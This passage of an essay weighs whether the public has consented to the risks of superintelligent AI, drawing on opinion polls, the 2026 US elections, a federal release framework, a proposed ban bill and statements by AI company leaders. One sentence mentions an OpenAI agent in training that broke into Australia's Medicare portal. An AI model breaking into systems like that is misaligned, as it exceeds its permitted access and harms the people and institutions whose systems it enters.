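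| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | Over 2,000 British adults | Ban AI smarter than humans: 60%; make developers prove safety before release: 87% |
| Pew Research Center, 2025 | Adults in 25 countries | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life: about 50% in the US, 16% in South Korea |

The AP-NORC result has a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Majorities of both Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) said AI was developing "too fast". About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that slightly under half said the same about competing with China, which is President Trump's reason for opposing a slowdown.

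The Institute's question comes closer to catastrophic AI risk, but its 64 per cent combines people who never want superhuman AI to exist with people who would welcome it once it was proved safe. Those two groups would vote differently if that proof arrived. Campaign groups also choose their own questions, and few people would say they oppose proving that something is safe. The British respondents might have been less likely to demand proof if the question had mentioned that waiting for it could delay a cure for cancer. A fair test of Bostrom's gamble would have to state both the odds and the potential benefits, and none of these questions did.

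Even a perfect poll could not amount to consent. A poll of 2,000 people does not ask everyone else, and its respondents do not think they are agreeing to anything binding. If 90 per cent had said that AI was developing at about the right pace, the other 10 per cent would still not be obliged to accept the danger. A poll is not a mandate either, because its result has no legal authority and respondents have usually not heard both sides argued first.

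Polls are still useful evidence against the claim that the public quietly approves. They also count against the claim that people would consent if asked, since most of those polled are unhappy with the pace of AI development. Torres predicts in Truthdig that the public would probably end the whole endeavour if it could vote. That doesn't follow from the polls, because people can think AI is moving too fast without wanting to stop it, and about half of the adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it highly important for the government to promote technological innovation.

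### An election, an order and a bill

AI was newly prominent in the campaign for the November 2026 US elections. The law firm WilmerHale reported that candidates of both parties talked about lost jobs, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. None of these issues involves human extinction. The Democrats won both houses of Congress. According to an analysis in Transformer, a publication on AI policy, AI did not decide many votes outside some local races and ballot measures, though campaign groups that favoured AI safety did well and the industry's own groups did badly.

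A voter who wanted to refuse the risk of superintelligence would have struggled to do so. When AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23 per cent said the Democrats, 21 per cent said the Republicans, and 39 per cent trusted neither. The new Congress can fairly claim that voters want it to deal with AI, but not that they accepted or rejected a particular chance of catastrophe.

In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most capable AI models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly does not require a licence and, read literally, approves nothing. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, then let them return on 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

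If that is right, the two models that returned have something like official permission. It has some democratic basis, because an elected president's administration gave it. But Congress did not pass a law setting the standard, and the public cannot see what standard officials applied. In addition, the framework is about release, and a model can do harm before it is released. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was still in training, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

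Coxon's resignation prompted Senator Bernie Sanders to promise a bill, and later in September he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department to deal with it. The bill has not become law, but developers cannot treat that as permission, because most bills never reach a vote, whatever legislators think of them. If both houses had debated the ban and rejected it, developers could say that the country's representatives had considered stopping them and decided not to, though some members might have voted no because they disliked the new department.

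### What developers say about their own mandate

On *60 Minutes* in November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei who had elected him and Altman. Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one" (quoted in Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). He said he was uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, and wanted regulation. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, he also calls AI "an experiment" and says Anthropic is trying to put guardrails on it. Yampolskiy, who wants superintelligence banned, also uses the word "experiment".

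A few months later, Amodei said in an interview that power had become concentrated in the industry "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*). Luck may well explain why his company is at the front rather than someone else's, but he chose to found an AI company while believing that AI might be catastrophic.

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, proposes that qualified outsiders test every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that would speed up the other three. The government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. In November, after Axios reported that some of his staff thought humanity should eventually hand some decisions to AI, Amodei wrote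 that AI must remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes".

The journalist Garrison Lovely argues in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) that any legitimate process would begin with whether to build a technology like frontier AI, and that companies ask the public only how to adjust it. His example is an exercise in which Anthropic and a non-profit organisation invited about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide Claude, and Anthropic decided what to do with their answers.

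In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei responds to this kind of objection by rejecting the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with a set chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern the technology, so the question is how to build it as well as whether to. He is right that the risk can change, but the question of whether to build it remains, and he decided that for himself when he entered the field.

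Amodei's timetable is a further difficulty. Lovely quotes a September 2026 interview in which Amodei favoured some kind of joint oversight by democratic governments but said it would be "the work of years". In June he had written that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" was likely if present trends continued for only another year or two. On that timetable, such AI will exist before anyone has the authority to approve it, unless companies slow down, as he has urged since September.

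Lovely overstates his case when he says that Amodei would apparently never accept being fully subordinate to any government, since Anthropic withdrew its two best models when the government forced it to. Lovely's claim that nobody would vote for this technology if given the chance is a guess.

In 2016, Altman explained a plan for an elected board, which OpenAI never set up. He said that if he were an outsider he would be asking "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" Ten years later, just after OpenAI signed an American defence contract, he called for a debate about whether an elected government or "unelected private companies" should have more power over advanced AI, according to The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry*. Either answer would suit most of the world badly, because people outside the United States don't elect the American government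 or the companies.

Altman and Amodei both now say that humans must stay in control. Amodei has accused unnamed rivals of using such phrases without substantially changing what they build. The phrase is also ambiguous in a way that matters for consent. An AI system that perfectly obeyed one company's staff would be under human control but could still leave everyone else with no say.

The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reports Coxon's view that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop AI this powerful. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he says he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead to cut corners. He had worked there for only four months and left two months before he would have received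 any shares. Giving up those shares makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

If AI companies agreed among themselves to slow down, people would be safer but would have no more say than before. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself and points out that Amodei, who proposes a slower pace, runs the company that is in the lead.

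### When failing to forbid is permission

Developers have a better argument than any of these: governments could stop them and have not. In June 2026, a single government department cut off access to two models worldwide, so officials evidently have the power, and they have not used it on most models.

Suppose blasting at a quarry might bring a hillside down on a town. If the town council has never heard of the danger, its silence isn't consent. If it hires a geologist, holds a public meeting and votes to let the blasting continue, the quarry's owner has the town's permission, even though no resident signed anything. If the council knows about the danger but keeps putting off a decision, because its members disagree or because the owner is withholding half of the geologist's report, it has failed to protect the town, but the owner would be wrong to claim that it decided to allow the blasting.

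A few years ago, the US Congress had barely considered the danger from AI. Its members now have a bill in front of them and worried voters, but they have so far put off passing a law that requires safety testing. AI companies hold part of the evidence lawmakers would need.

Some states have done more. Rogelberg reports that 38 have adopted or enacted AI transparency and safety measures, and Amodei's June essay mentions transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. These laws are weak evidence of authorisation. A legislature that requires developers to disclose their safety procedures presumably expects development to continue, but a law can require disclosure of something without approving it, as when factories must report chemical spills. California's legislature also cannot accept a risk on behalf of people in Mongolia, whose own government could not stop the work.

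A second argument is that no country has ever held a referendum before adopting a general-purpose technology such as electricity or the computer. The journalist Derek Thompson asked Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, why private firms should be allowed to build AI for profit if it resembles nuclear weapons, which American law does not let them build. Clark answered that AI is "like everything", a factory that produces cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons at once.

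The public could insist on deciding about the most dangerous technologies without holding a referendum on everything, which would be absurd. Lovely suggests one sufficiently narrow question, whether to let AI systems build their own more capable successors. He imagines a citizens' assembly deciding it, or a referendum on the scale of Brexit. Electricity is also a weaker precedent than it seems for going ahead without a vote, because the people who built the first power stations did not think there was a one-in-ten chance that it would kill everyone.

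Waiting for approval would also lead to preventable deaths if AI is as useful as its developers hope. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He notes that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to win American or European approval, and a worldwide decision about superintelligence could easily take longer. Requiring approval might also protect the companies that already had it. In 2025 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused people issuing such warnings of using dubious studies to get freely available models regulated out of existence.

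The hardest of these problems is when to ask the public. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. Voters in 2015 could not have known what they were being asked about, and by 2035, when they might know, it might be too late to refuse. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, quoted by Castro, fears that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand the systems that run finance and politics. This is a reason to ask more than once, at points fixed in advance, such as before developers let AI design its successors.

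Getting the public's approval would take time and money, which may justify going ahead without a vote. But someone who makes that argument is no longer claiming that the public has agreed to the risks.

### Making silence mean no

The Superintelligence Statement, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". This would reverse the present default, which lets developers proceed without public agreement. Signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon.

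It is sensible to have two separate conditions, because people who understand the technology can judge whether a superintelligence would be controllable, but it is not for them to decide whether the world should want one. Under the Statement, a company that satisfied every expert would still have to persuade everyone else, and it could not treat their silence as agreement.

The Statement does not specify whose buy-in is needed or how strong it must be. A poll would be too weak, and a referendum in one country would leave out most of the people exposed. Even a worldwide majority would amount to collective authorisation rather than actual consent. A very demanding standard, however, would in effect be a permanent ban. Some signers might accept that, but the Statement does not call for it.

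A ban would affect people who had not agreed to it either. An old woman hoping for a cure could complain that the signers never asked her. Even if withholding a cure does not count as endangering her, she would have as good a claim as anyone to help decide when the ban should end.
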